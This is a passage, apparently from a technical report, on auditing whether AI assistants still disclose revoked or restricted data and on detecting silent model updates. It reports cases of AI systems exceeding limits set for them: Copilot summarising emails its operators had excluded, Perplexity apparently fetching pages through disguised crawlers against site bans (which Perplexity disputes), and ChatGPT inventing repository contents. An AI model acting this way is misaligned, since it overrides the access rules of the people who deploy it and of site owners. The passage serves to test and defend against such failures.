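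Sun and colleagues acknowledge that many products have no switch for turning retrieval on or off. Testers can still rule out the original training as the source of a planted fact if they wrote the fact after that training ended.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a company has revoked 1,000 records and 2% of them, or 20, are still live in the index. A membership test that detects 70% of live records and gives a false alarm on 5% of the others will flag 14 of the 20. It will also flag 49 of the 980 records that are properly gone. The share of alarms that are real is

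14 / (14 + 49) ≈ 22%

For an affected person, an alarm about their own record is therefore not proof of a violation, although it raises the probability from 2% to 22%. Chen and colleagues' result would also be weaker if violations were rare. They calculate that 87% of alarms in their first task were real, but half of their models were violators. If only 2% of providers broke the rule, about 12% of alarms would be real.

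A stricter threshold raises the share of alarms that are real. With a 1% false alarm rate and the detection rates that Nguyen and colleagues measured, that share would be between 38% and 65% in this example. Repeating the same questions helps much less, because a near-duplicate that caused a false alarm once will cause it again. A better follow-up is to look for a different kind of evidence, such as by asking about a detail that appears in the revoked version but in none of the drafts.

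### Revealing that a record exists

A membership test may reveal to an outsider that a system holds a document, even if the system never discloses the document's wording. *E-MIA* (2026) makes this point about retrieval systems in general. Sometimes this is harmless, since everyone knows that human resources keeps a file on each employee. But if the teammate learns that there is a disciplinary file on Dana, or a draft settlement with her, the harm is done even if nobody reads the document.

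Revealing that a record exists breaks some policies but not others, so the tester should count it separately from leaks of facts. Planted documents make it measurable. The tester invents two company names, picks one at random, and writes a settlement agreement with that company only. From the revoked account, the tester asks about both companies, then gives the two answers to a reader who must pick the company that has an agreement. If the assistant refuses to discuss one company and finds nothing on the other, the reader can easily pick the first. Over 40 such pairs, a reader who learned nothing from the answers would pick correctly about 20 times, and would get 30 or more right by luck in only about one of 900 such tests.

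### Scoring the answers

The simplest way to detect a leak is exact match, in which software searches each answer for the expected words. This works for a random code if the software also allows for "482 915" and for digits written out as words, but it works poorly for ordinary facts. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, two people rated 144 answers against their source documents without knowing which model or defence had produced them. Exact match flagged only 51.8% of the answers in which the raters found some recovered content (its sensitivity), and correctly passed 96.6% of those in which they found none (its specificity). The software and the raters disagreed partly because the software looked for three particular facts per document, while the raters counted anything from the source.

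Entailment models handle rewording better. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a document that prescribes 500 mg twice daily and an answer that says 1 g per day, which agree but share few words. To find a leak, the tester checks whether the *answer* implies the restricted fact. Membership tests check the reverse, whether the *document* supports the answer, but a document can support many commonplace statements that reveal nothing.

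A language model can also judge each answer by reading it with the question and the restricted fact. It may detect that "nothing strenuous, given her cardiologist's advice" reveals the restricted fact about Dana. The judge's error rates depend on which model is used and how it is instructed, so the tester has to measure them on hand-labelled answers from the same kind of test, and again whenever the model or instructions change.

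Once the tester has those error rates, a standard formula corrects the leak rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If exact match has the error rates above and flags 10% of answers, the corrected leak rate is (0.10 + 0.966 − 1) / (0.518 + 0.966 − 1), or about 13.6%. The corrected rate is higher because the scorer missed more leaks than it falsely flagged. If it flags 3%, the result is slightly below zero, so false alarms alone could account for every flagged answer. These corrections are uncertain because the error rates are estimates. The 95% range for the specificity runs from 82.8% to 99.4%, and across that range an observed 10% could correspond to anything from no leaks to about 18%.

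The same correction works for membership tests. In the example with 1,000 revoked records, the test flags 6.3% of them, and the correction gives (0.063 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 2%, which is the true share still live. The company would learn roughly how many records are still live, but couldn't tell which ones from the flags.

When the test uses real facts, the account that never had access also serves as a check, because the same scorer grades its answers. If the scorer flags 8% of the revoked account's answers and 7% of the other's, most of the apparent leaks are unrelated to the revocation and may be scoring errors, guesses or facts available elsewhere. Past access might explain the difference of about one percentage point, but confirming a difference that small would take thousands of probes from each account.

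## Tests and failures in live products

A tester can seldom arrange all three accounts on someone else's product. The public evidence about live assistants comes mainly from security companies, customers and website owners who noticed something wrong and tried to find out what had happened. Their tests are rougher than the laboratory experiments, but they are run on systems that people actually use.

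### Closed code repositories in Microsoft Copilot

Programmers store code on GitHub in repositories, which their owners can make public or private. In August 2024, a LinkedIn post claimed that OpenAI was training on private repositories and exposing their contents. Lasso, which sells security tools for AI systems, investigated. According to its *Wayback Copilot* (2025), the repository in question had once been public, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, still listed its pages. ChatGPT searched with Bing but didn't have the code. When Lasso asked repeatedly, ChatGPT both said it had no access and invented contents to fit the repository's name.

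Lasso then found that Bing also listed one of Lasso's own repositories, which had briefly been public by mistake. By then, GitHub showed a "page not found" error to anyone without permission. ChatGPT sometimes confirmed that the repository existed but gave none of its contents. Microsoft's public assistant, Copilot, returned real data from the period when the repository was public. Lasso could tell true answers from invented ones because it owned the code.

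The code probably came from Bing's cache, which held copies of pages the search engine had visited earlier. Making a repository private restricts who can open it on GitHub but doesn't remove a copy Bing has already made. Lasso couldn't see inside Copilot, so it wrote only that the assistant was "seemingly" retrieving such a copy. The comparison with ChatGPT fits this explanation, because both assistants could search Bing's listings but only Copilot returned the code.

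To find out how common the problem was, Lasso listed organisations' repositories that had been public at some point in 2024, picked out those that no longer opened, and looked for them in the cache. It recovered pages from 20,580 repositories, belonging to 16,290 organisations. Lasso made this count entirely through the cache, and it shows Copilot's own answers for only two repositories.

| What Lasso checked | Where it looked | What it found |
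|---|---|---|
| One of its own private repositories | ChatGPT and Copilot | Copilot returned contents; ChatGPT at most confirmed that it existed |
| Repositories public in 2024 and closed since | Bing's cache | Pages from 20,580 repositories |
| One repository removed from GitHub, after Microsoft's fix | Copilot | Copilot returned the contents of a file |

TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025) went further and reported that all of the more than 20,000 repositories still had data accessible through Copilot. That may be true, but nobody measured how often the contents of a cached page appeared in Copilot's answers. A small random sample would have provided an estimate. If Lasso had tested 100 of the 20,580 repositories and Copilot had disclosed contents from 60, the true share would probably be between 50% and 69%, or roughly 10,000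 to 14,000 repositories.

The count also doesn't measure how much of the material was secret. Some owners may have made a repository private only because the code was out of date. Lasso found more than 300 keys, tokens and other secrets in the cached pages, and advised the organisations to replace them. Replacing a key works even if the assistant keeps repeating the old one, because the old key no longer opens anything, but there is no similar remedy for personal information such as Dana's heart condition. The list of affected organisations is also disputed. Amazon told TechCrunch that the problem did not affect it, and Lasso removed its references to Amazon's cloud business on legal advice but stood by the research.

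Lasso reported the problem to Microsoft in November 2024. By Lasso's account, Microsoft rated it as low severity and called the caching acceptable, but within two weeks removed the links to cached pages and closed the cache to the public. TechCrunch says the links were removed in December, while a press release from Lasso (2025) says public access was restricted in January. Microsoft did not answer TechCrunch's questions, so the only account of its reasoning comes from Lasso, which was criticising it.

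On 14 January 2025, Lasso tried again with another repository, which GitHub no longer showed after Microsoft took legal action against a group that used the tool it contained. Copilot still returned the contents of one of the repository's files. Lasso concluded that Microsoft had blocked people's access to the cache but not the assistant's. A tester who checked only for the old links would have thought the fix worked, so a retest has to go through the assistant again.

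However, this retest is weaker evidence than the first finding. Lasso had not written the file and does not describe checking it against an original. ChatGPT had already generated plausible but made-up contents for a closed repository in the same investigation. The tool had also been public, so another website could have held a copy.

### Labelled emails that Copilot summarised anyway

A company may want to keep an assistant away from a document even when the person asking is allowed to read it. In Microsoft 365, an administrator can do this with a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that bars Copilot from processing files and emails with a given label, such as "Confidential". In early 2026, Copilot Chat, the product's chat window, summarised such emails anyway if they were in the user's Sent Items or Drafts folder. Microsoft attributed this to "a code issue". Emails in other folders appear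 to have been unaffected, and TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) also reported that the inbox was unaffected.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Customers first reported the problem |
| 3 February | Microsoft issued an advisory and began to deploy a fix |
| 10 February | Microsoft was still rolling out the fix, and now dated the problem from 21 January |
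| 18 February | Microsoft said it was contacting some of the affected users |
| 20 February | The fix had reached most of the affected systems |

Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), by Tony Redmond, a specialist in Microsoft's office software, dates the first report to 21 January. The fault may be older. The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* found it unclear whether that was the day of the first complaints or the day a faulty update arrived. TechInformed (2026) found no public figure for the number of customers or emails affected.

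Customers could easily have missed the advisory. The Stack, which saw a log of Microsoft's alerts, reports that Microsoft found the cause and began deploying a patch within three hours of logging the problem. But the first alert described only a chat feature "improperly summarizing email messages". An administrator who read that might not have realised that a confidentiality rule had stopped working. The press didn't report the problem for two weeks.

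Microsoft later told The Stack that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". The user had written the affected messages, so showing that user a summary was not a leak by the definition used here. However, the companies had forbidden the assistant to use the text, and breaking that rule could still expose information to other people. Suppose the human resources officer who wrote a confidential email about Dana asks Copilot to draft an announcement for the team. If Copilot draws on the Sent Items folder, the heart condition may end up in the draft, and the officer may send it without noticing. The Stack asked Microsoft whether sensitive information had crossed such boundaries within organisations, but Microsoft did not answer.

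### A test that came after the repair

Redmond tested the policy himself by sending an email labelled "Confidential" about a fictitious Project Bunny and asking Copilot Chat to search for information about the project. Copilot answered that it could find an internal reference but could not disclose the content because of the message's sensitivity.

This is a small planted-fact test. The reply is more informative than no reply would have been, because it shows that the search reached the email and that something then withheld the text. Redmond had sent the message, so a copy would normally have been in Sent Items, one of the two affected folders.

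The acknowledgement also matches Microsoft's policy, which states that an excluded item may still appear among an answer's citations, although Copilot doesn't use its content. It would still violate noninterference, though Redmond, who had written the message, learned nothing from it. A company that wants to hide a document's existence needs a different control, and a tester who counted every mention of Project Bunny as a failure would be testing for something Microsoft hadn't promised.

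The fix had reached Redmond's organisation by the time he ran this test. According to the advisory, the organisation had been affected, but he hadn't noticed until a reader's comment pointed it out. His clean result covers only one question on one day in February. It can't show what Copilot would have disclosed in January, because Microsoft had replaced the code and customers can't run the old version. The same test in January would probably have exposed the fault. Only dated answers from that time could now show when the fault began in a particular organisation.

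Redmond also doesn't describe asking a question without the policy in place. In *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, Bertram (2026) gives a fuller procedure, in which administrators record the answer to a question before the policy exists and ask the same question again once it is in force. The first answer is the positive control. Microsoft warns that a policy change can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, so if the second answer is recorded too early, an apparent failure might only reflect that delay.

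### Why a thousand inbox questions would have missed it

Suppose a company had tested the policy in January with 3,000 questions, all about labelled messages in the inbox, and found no leaks. The calculation given earlier would have put the leak rate below 0.1%. That figure would have been correct for the inbox, but it would not have applied to Sent Items, where the policy may have failed every time.

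Spreading far fewer questions over more folders would have worked better. At the 60% elicitation rate from the earlier example, four varied questions will almost always catch a complete failure in one folder, so ten folders need only about 40 questions. The tester should put a different invented fact in each folder, because the same email can pass from Drafts to Sent Items and to a colleague's inbox. If all the copies contain the same fact, the tester can't tell from an answer which folder failed.

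Protection can vary by app as well as by folder. Microsoft's statement to The Stack refers to folders in the desktop version of Outlook, its email program. Bertram describes a setting that keeps labelled content from Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, but leaves it available in Copilot Chat and in Teams, the company's messaging program. Five folders, three apps and two labels already make 30 combinations to test. It seems sensible to start with the ones people use most for confidential work, which would surely include the folder for sent messages. Redmond wondered why Microsoft's own testing had not covered that folder.

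Some gaps are by design. According to Microsoft's documentation, the policy covers only emails sent since 1 January 2025 and excludes calendar invitations. It covers only files stored in two of Microsoft's services, and it doesn't check files that users upload directly into a question. If Copilot summarises a confidential calendar invitation, the policy is working as documented, although the customer may not have known about the exclusion. The tester should report such gaps separately from faults, because Microsoft may fix a fault in an update, but the customer has to close a documented gap by other means.

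### Websites that barred crawlers from the start

In August 2025, Cloudflare published a test of Perplexity, an assistant that answers questions from the web, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (Corral, Singhal and colleagues). Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, ran the test after some customers complained that Perplexity still obtained their pages even though they had barred its crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages automatically.

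The testers bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and that nobody could have found through a link. On each they placed a robots.txt file, which site owners use to tell automated visitors what they may read. The file barred all automated visitors from the entire site. The testers also set up rules to block the two crawlers that Perplexity publicly acknowledges. When they asked Perplexity about the domains, it described their content in detail.

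Since the content existed nowhere else, the barred pages were the only plausible source. Cloudflare also controlled the servers, so it could see the visits to those pages. Some came from a program that presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and changed its network address when it was blocked. When Cloudflare blocked that program too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer and lost the details of the original pages, which suggests that the earlier details had come through those visits.

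Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT's crawler fetched the robots.txt file, which banned it, and stopped. When Cloudflare lifted the ban but showed the crawler a page refusing access, the crawler stopped again. The server records help rule out the possibility that ChatGPT's answer lacked the content only because ChatGPT never tried to look.

Perplexity denied the accusation. According to ITPro's *Perplexity hits back at Cloudflare amid claims of website 'stealth crawling'*, a spokesperson called the research a "sales pitch" and said that the program in question "isn't even ours". In a longer reply, *Agents or Bots?* (2025), Perplexity argued that a program fetching a page because a user has just asked about it acts for that user and shouldn't count as a crawler that gathers pages in bulk. It also said that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of BrowserBase, an outside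 service that runs web browsers remotely. Cloudflare attributed three to six million disguised requests a day to Perplexity, which said that it sent fewer than 45,000 a day through BrowserBase.

If Perplexity is right about the traffic, at most 1.5% of the disguised requests were made on its behalf, and Cloudflare greatly overestimated the scale. But Perplexity didn't mention the test domains in its reply, so its answers about them remain unexplained. It might have obtained those pages through a contractor, BrowserBase. Perplexity's argument that it was acting for users raises a real dispute over what a robots.txt file should cover, but the argument is less convincing for these domains, because Cloudflare had also blocked the crawler that Perplexity declares for users' requests.

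Cloudflare had a commercial interest in the result. A month earlier it had launched a system that lets website owners block AI crawlers, with plans to admit only those that pay, and its post recommends its own blocking products. The post doesn't state how many domains Cloudflare created or how many questions it asked, and Perplexity complained that Cloudflare had refused to explain its methods. If a website owner with nothing to sell repeated the test, that would be more useful than further argument. But Cloudflare expected the behaviour to change as soon as the post appeared, so, as with the emails, a later test that didn't find the behaviour wouldn't show that the original finding was wrong.

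Cloudflare's test also concerns a standing prohibition. Its domains had never admitted crawlers, so Perplexity had no earlier copy of the pages. To test a withdrawn permission, Cloudflare would have had to admit the crawler first and block it later. An assistant could pass Cloudflare's test by not fetching blocked pages and still answer from a page cached before access was withdrawn, as Copilot apparently did with Lasso's code.

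### Deleted files in OpenAI's file search

OpenAI lets software developers upload files to a "vector store", a searchable collection that a model can use to answer questions. A thread on its developer forum, *File_search returns results from deleted files no longer linked*, reports that searches still return results from deleted files, a failure that a revocation test is meant to catch. One user replies that the fault is known and complains about months of problems with the stores, and another guesses that the deleted files are stuck in an unfinished state, but neither describes a test.

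Other threads support parts of the claim. In *The Assistant API responds by including the non-existent file in the annotation*, a developer found that an assistant's answers still cited deleted files. The citations stopped when the developer disconnected the store and returned when the developer reconnected it, which suggests that they came from the store or something attached to it. The developer doesn't say whether the answers also contained text from the deleted files.

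In May 2026, several developers wrote in the thread *Vector Store file delete is not removing the file from vector store* that OpenAI's system reported each deletion as successful, but the files stayed in the store's list, in some cases for days, and continued to count towards the developers' usage. One participant couldn't reproduce the fault. OpenAI's staff later wrote that engineers had deployed a fix, and two developers found that deletion seemed to work again. One of them then noticed that the system also reported success when asked to delete a file from a store that had never held it.

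The fault seems to have come back about two months later. Someone replying in *Unable to delete or load Vector Store files* wrote that it was reproducible and that the system usually reported a deletion without removing the file from the store. OpenAI's team answered that it was investigating.

These reports are good evidence that a confirmation message doesn't prove deletion. They are weaker evidence of disclosure, because a file can remain in a list after the search has stopped using it. The search can also keep using a file that has disappeared from the list, so an empty list wouldn't prove that the file is out of reach. A developer could check with a planted code, but no one in these forum posts reports doing so, so the original claim remains plausible but unconfirmed.

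### When the permission itself is wrong

In a TikTok sketch from December 2026, a fictional employee named Brenda asks Copilot to help with her goals for the next quarter. Copilot consults a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February. The Fortune article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) uses the sketch to explain a problem that companies call oversharing. Copilot follows employees' permissions, but many employees can see much more than anyone intended, through sites shared with the whole company, public links and groups whose membership nobody has reviewed in years.

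It is unclear how often this leads to a disclosure. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, told John that his company had seen "many cases" of agents revealing material to employees who shouldn't have had access. Zenity sells tools for controlling such agents, and the article gives no details of the cases. Microsoft counts oversharing among the most common risks when a company introduces Copilot. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey by the software vendor Syskit in which only 43% of organisations with AI agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permissions review.

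An assistant can turn an old permissions mistake into a disclosure. Finding the restructuring file might once have taken a curious employee hours of searching, and most would have given up, but with Copilot an ordinary request for help is enough. The disclosure can therefore begin on the day a company switches the assistant on, although no permission has changed. An audit that only queried the assistant before and after a permission change would not test for it.

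The same mistake can undo a revocation. Suppose human resources removes the team from the access list for Dana's file on Monday, but a sharing link from last year still opens the file to the whole company. On Tuesday, the assistant tells the teammate about the heart condition. A tester who judges the assistant by the system's permissions will conclude that it behaved correctly, because the teammate does have access, even though human resources would consider the disclosure a leak.

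The tester therefore needs a statement of the intended policy that doesn't come from the system under test. The person responsible for the file should write it before anyone looks up the current permissions. For Dana it might read: "From Monday, nobody outside human resources may learn from the assistant why Dana is away, or that a medical file about her exists. Human resources staff may open the file, but the assistant may not summarise it for them." The rule against revealing that the file exists settles in advance how to score an answer like the one about Project Bunny, and the rule against summaries covers the kind of failure that occurred with the labelled emails.

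With that statement, the tester can compare what should happen with what the system permits and what the assistant answers.

| Intended policy for this person | System's permission | The assistant's answer | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| May not know | Closed | Discloses the fact | The assistant, its index or a surviving copy |
| May not know | Open | Discloses the fact | The permission |
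| May not know | Open | Withholds the fact | The permission, since another question may bring the fact out |
| May know | Closed | Withholds the fact | The permission, which is too narrow |
| May read the file, but the assistant may not use it | Open | Summarises the file | The rule that excludes the file, or its enforcement |

A confidentiality label can't replace the written statement. Bertram warns that a file may be labelled "Highly Confidential" without any rule that makes Copilot act on the label. In his example, an analyst can still read a library of board papers because of a project group from three years ago. A rule that excludes files with that label would stop Copilot from summarising the papers, but the analyst could still open them. The papers could also still appear in citations, where a title like that of Brenda's file would be enough to reveal the secret.

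## Detecting that the model behind an assistant has changed

Suppose human resources writes down its policy for Dana's file, runs the three-account test in November and finds no leak. By December nobody at the company has changed the file, but the supplier may have replaced the model with a newer one, trained it further, rewritten its hidden instructions or begun sending some questions to a cheaper model. The November test would then have been run on a different system, even if the product's name is the same.

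*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see but that the provider doesn't publicly tie to a named version and date. The paper examined the public documents of nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that none of the companies gave outsiders a way to verify that the model now answering is the one in its safety report. Model names are also unreliable, since DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the seven companies that also run a comparable chatbot discloses which dated version of the model the chatbot uses.

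Some changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

### Comparing two sets of answers

An outsider can put the same questions to the system in November and December and test whether both sets of answers come from the same distribution. The hypothesis that nothing has changed is

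P_Nov(answer | q) = P_Dec(answer | q) for every question q in the test

Because individual answers vary anyway, the tester needs to know whether November's answers differ from December's by more than they differ among themselves.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the problem in this form. They worked with application programming interfaces (APIs), through which software sends questions straight to a model. An endpoint is the address at which one provider serves one model. Their most efficient test lines up two answers to the same question and counts the positions at which they have the same word fragment or character. If S is the average count over many pairs, the distance between the two months is

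D = S(Nov, Nov) + S(Dec, Dec) − 2 × S(Nov, Dec)

Suppose two November answers agree at 12 positions on average, as do two December answers, but a November answer and a December answer agree at only 9. Then D is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To find out whether 6 is large, the tester can split all the answers at random into two groups and recalculate D, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of those splits give a D of 6 or more, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level.

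In simulations with 25 questions and about ten answers to each, this test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models. It could also detect that a model had received extra training on computer code, even when the questions only asked the model to continue Wikipedia passages. A tester may therefore be able to notice a change without asking about the restricted subject.

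Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Anyone can download Llama's weights, so they could compare each endpoint with the original. They flagged 11 as different from Meta's version, but this doesn't show that any of them changed during the summer. To detect a change over time, the tester needs an earlier sample from the same endpoint.

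Repeating the test also produces false alarms. A daily comparison at the 5% level would raise about 18 a year for a model that never changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that addresses this by adding up evidence over successive comparisons and declaring a change only when the total passes a threshold. Each round takes 800 short requests. In controlled trials, the system detected a change of model, software or numerical precision at the next round, but took 18 rounds to detect a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words.

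### Ranking answers against a trusted copy

A test that counts matching character positions is sensitive to trivial formatting differences. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports on an endpoint that omitted the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one place. The test by Gao and colleagues flagged this endpoint every time, but only 21% of the time once the researchers restored the space.

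One method compares the provider's answers with those of an authentic copy of the model on the tester's computer. For each of 100 questions, the tester collects one answer from the provider and 100 from the copy. The tester then uses the copy to rank each word in all 101 answers by its place in the copy's list of likely next words, where the most likely word has rank 1. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its words' ranks, so surprising words raise it.

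The tester then finds where the provider's answer falls among the copy's 100 answers. If the two models are the same, the provider's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere, so over 100 questions about ten of its answers should land in each tenth of the range. If 30 land in the most surprising tenth, the provider is probably serving something else. A standard statistical test measures how far the positions differ from an even spread.

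The method needs only one answer per question, and the questions can come from real users' conversations, so a provider would struggle to recognise the test and treat it differently. It was good at detecting hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety rules, but no better than chance at detecting mildly compressed versions of two of the three models tested.

To audit an assistant this way, the tester must be able to run a copy of the original model, which rules out closed models such as those behind ChatGPT.

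### Reading the model's probabilities

Before a model picks its next token (usually a word or part of a word), it calculates a probability for every candidate. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these logarithms to detect changes to the model from a single token of output.

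The researchers send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities. These vary between requests even when the model hasn't changed, partly because a server processes each request together with other people's. So they average each token's log probability over several requests, then take the mean absolute difference between the earlier and later averages. They again shuffle the requests between the two periods to see how large a difference chance could produce.

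In tests on five small open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. Given one comparison with a changed model and one with an unchanged model, it scored the changed one higher 91.5% of the time, compared with 67% for the paper's version of the full-answer test. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year with this method and $146 with the full-answer test.

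However, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. Providers can also restrict access. On 24 September 2025, within a single hour, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. Contracts may be another obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies they examined had terms that either forbid benchmarking or restrict competitive use so broadly that they might cover benchmarking.

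### Questions on the border between two answers

In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues achieved similar sensitivity from the output words alone. Their method, B3IT, uses "border inputs", which are questions for which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely.

Suppose the model must begin its reply with "Yes" or "No". It gives each word a score, and if g is the score of "Yes" minus the score of "No", then at temperature T

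P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

When the scores are tied, g is zero and the model outputs "Yes" half the time at any temperature T. If an update then raises the score of "Yes" by only 0.01, dividing by a small T magnifies the difference.

| Temperature | P(Yes), tied before the update | P(Yes), "Yes" ahead by 2 before the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.25% | 88.1% → 88.2% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | over 99.9% → over 99.9% |
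| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | over 99.9% → over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 50% → over 99.9% | over 99.9% → over 99.9% |

At a temperature of 1, the tester would need many thousands of answers to detect either shift. At 0.001, a question that used to get both answers gets only one after the shift, but a question with a clear favourite does not help detect it. Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but they do in practice because computers round the scores. Small fluctuations between requests then determine which answer is chosen.

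B3IT has two stages. In the first, the tester sends many very short random inputs three times each, at the lowest temperature available, and keeps those that produce more than one first token. The tester then sends each of these inputs 50 times to record how often each first token appears. In the second stage, the tester sends five of the inputs to the endpoint three times each and compares the new first tokens with the recorded ones. The tester repeats this stage for as long as the monitoring lasts.

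Three repetitions of one input would give little evidence of a change, because an unchanged model that is evenly split between two tokens gives the same token all three times in a quarter of cases. The chance of this happening on all five inputs is only about one in 1,000. After a real change, the tester probably has to find new border inputs, because one model's border inputs seldom work on another.

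On the researchers' benchmark of altered models, B3IT scored 90% on the measure described above, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. The best alternative that used only output text scored 88% and cost $67 a year, about thirty times as much. The researchers also tested 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one border input on up to 78% of the endpoints.

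### How many suspected changes were real

The search on 131 endpoints showed only where the method could work. To find out how many models had changed, the researchers monitored a separate group of 53 endpoints. That monitoring, the earlier study of log probabilities, and the monitoring by Leshin and colleagues provide the main field evidence on changes over time.

| Study | What it followed | Suspected changes | Independently confirmed |
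|---|---|---|---|
| Chauvin and colleagues, log probabilities | 189 endpoints from 10 providers, hourly, over more than four months | 37, on 29 endpoints | None |
| Chauvin and colleagues, border inputs | 53 endpoints, daily, for 23 days | 8 endpoints | One, from a provider's public changelog |
| Leshin and colleagues, full answers | One open-weight model at several providers | No total published | One, by the provider |

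In the largest study, 34 of the 37 suspected changes were on open-weight models. Anyone can keep a copy of such a model, but the provider still decides which version to run and how, so what users get can change. Part of the imbalance comes from the sample, because about four-fifths of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host open models. Even so, those endpoints had roughly one suspected change per year of monitoring, compared with about one every four years for endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure. The 19 OpenAI endpoints had no suspected changes.

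Many endpoints joined the study late or left early, so the 189 were monitored for a combined total of only 42.8 years. The 37 suspected changes work out to 0.86 per endpoint per year. At a steady rate, about 7% of endpoints would change in a given month, so roughly that share of month-old API audits would be out of date for this reason alone. The true figure could be higher, because the researchers flagged only jumps at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation. It could also be lower, because they had no way to count false alarms, and two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same model.

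The researchers asked four providers about some of the earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At another provider, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts numbers into text.

The two confirmed cases had different causes. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a newer one with 14 billion. The company had announced this in its changelog, but software that requested the old model by name would have received answers from the new one. In the other case, the provider Parasail told Leshin and colleagues that it had moved the model to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The alarm correctly detected a shift in the outputs,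 but nobody had replaced the model.

Some endpoints vary so often that it is hard to identify a distinct change. In November 2025, nearly every check of one model at DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while checks of the same model on its developer's own endpoint triggered none. If a provider spreads requests over different machines, the answers can keep varying, and an auditor would then have no stable baseline to compare with.

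### From a model's API to a finished assistant

Dana's teammate doesn't use an API. The assistant adds hidden instructions, search results, and memories of past conversations to the prompt, and perhaps uses a router to pick a model for each question. It usually has no temperature setting and shows no log probabilities, so the two cheapest methods are unavailable or much weaker, but a tester can still compare full answers.

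Monitoring the corresponding API is a poor substitute for testing the chatbot itself. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to seven chatbot systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families and to the closest matching APIs. The APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the gap between two successive versions of the model. Giving the APIs publicly circulated versions of the chatbots' hidden instructions, or adjusting the temperature and reasoning settings, didn't reliably close it. Some of the gap may come from different model versions, since the companies don't reveal exactly which one a chatbot uses.

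A tester also cannot simply correct for the difference between the API and the chat interface, because its direction varies. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held long conversations in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o behaved about twice as badly through the API as in the ChatGPT interface, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. They used the API versions that OpenAI provides for studying its chatbot. They also tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, and its behaviour reversed completely.

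A test that needs only short text answers might work on a finished assistant. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model picks from a fixed set of letters, numbers or colours, 50 times for each of five questions. Because models have characteristic preferences, the test nearly always distinguished one from another in trials with 16 recent models. But it also raised alarms when only a model's instructions or settings had changed. With a moderate change, such as an instruction to answer directly, it flagged DeepSeek's unchanged model in at least 99% of audits. The researchers acknowledge that the test alone can't distinguish a new model from added retrieval, tools or other changes to the service.

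That sensitivity is partly an advantage for someone auditing revocation, because new hidden instructions can affect disclosure as much as a new model can. Memory and search results cause more trouble. If the assistant's memory records that it picked "blue" last week, it may pick "green" today even if the model is the same. Wang and colleagues reduced such effects by using new accounts, switching off memory and tools where they could, and opening a fresh browser for every question. These precautions make a change in the model easier to detect, but they remove the parts of the assistant where a revoked fact is most likely to remain, so the tester learns less about the assistant that Dana's colleagues use.

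A detected change also doesn't show that the assistant now discloses more or less. Parasail's new hardware may have altered a few words without affecting what the assistant reveals. A larger model like the one Together AI substituted might follow an instruction to withhold Dana's diagnosis more faithfully, or it might be better at inferring the diagnosis from her calendar. Only questions about the restricted fact can show whether disclosure has changed, so an alarm is a reason to rerun the disclosure test.

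Conversely, the assistant can start to leak while the model stays the same, for instance because an administrator has restored an old sharing link to Dana's file. A test that sends "x" or asks for a colour misses this leak because it never touches that file. A first-token test could also miss the removal of a filter that checks finished answers for medical details, because the answer to "x" contains none.

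## Repeating an audit while model, index and policy change

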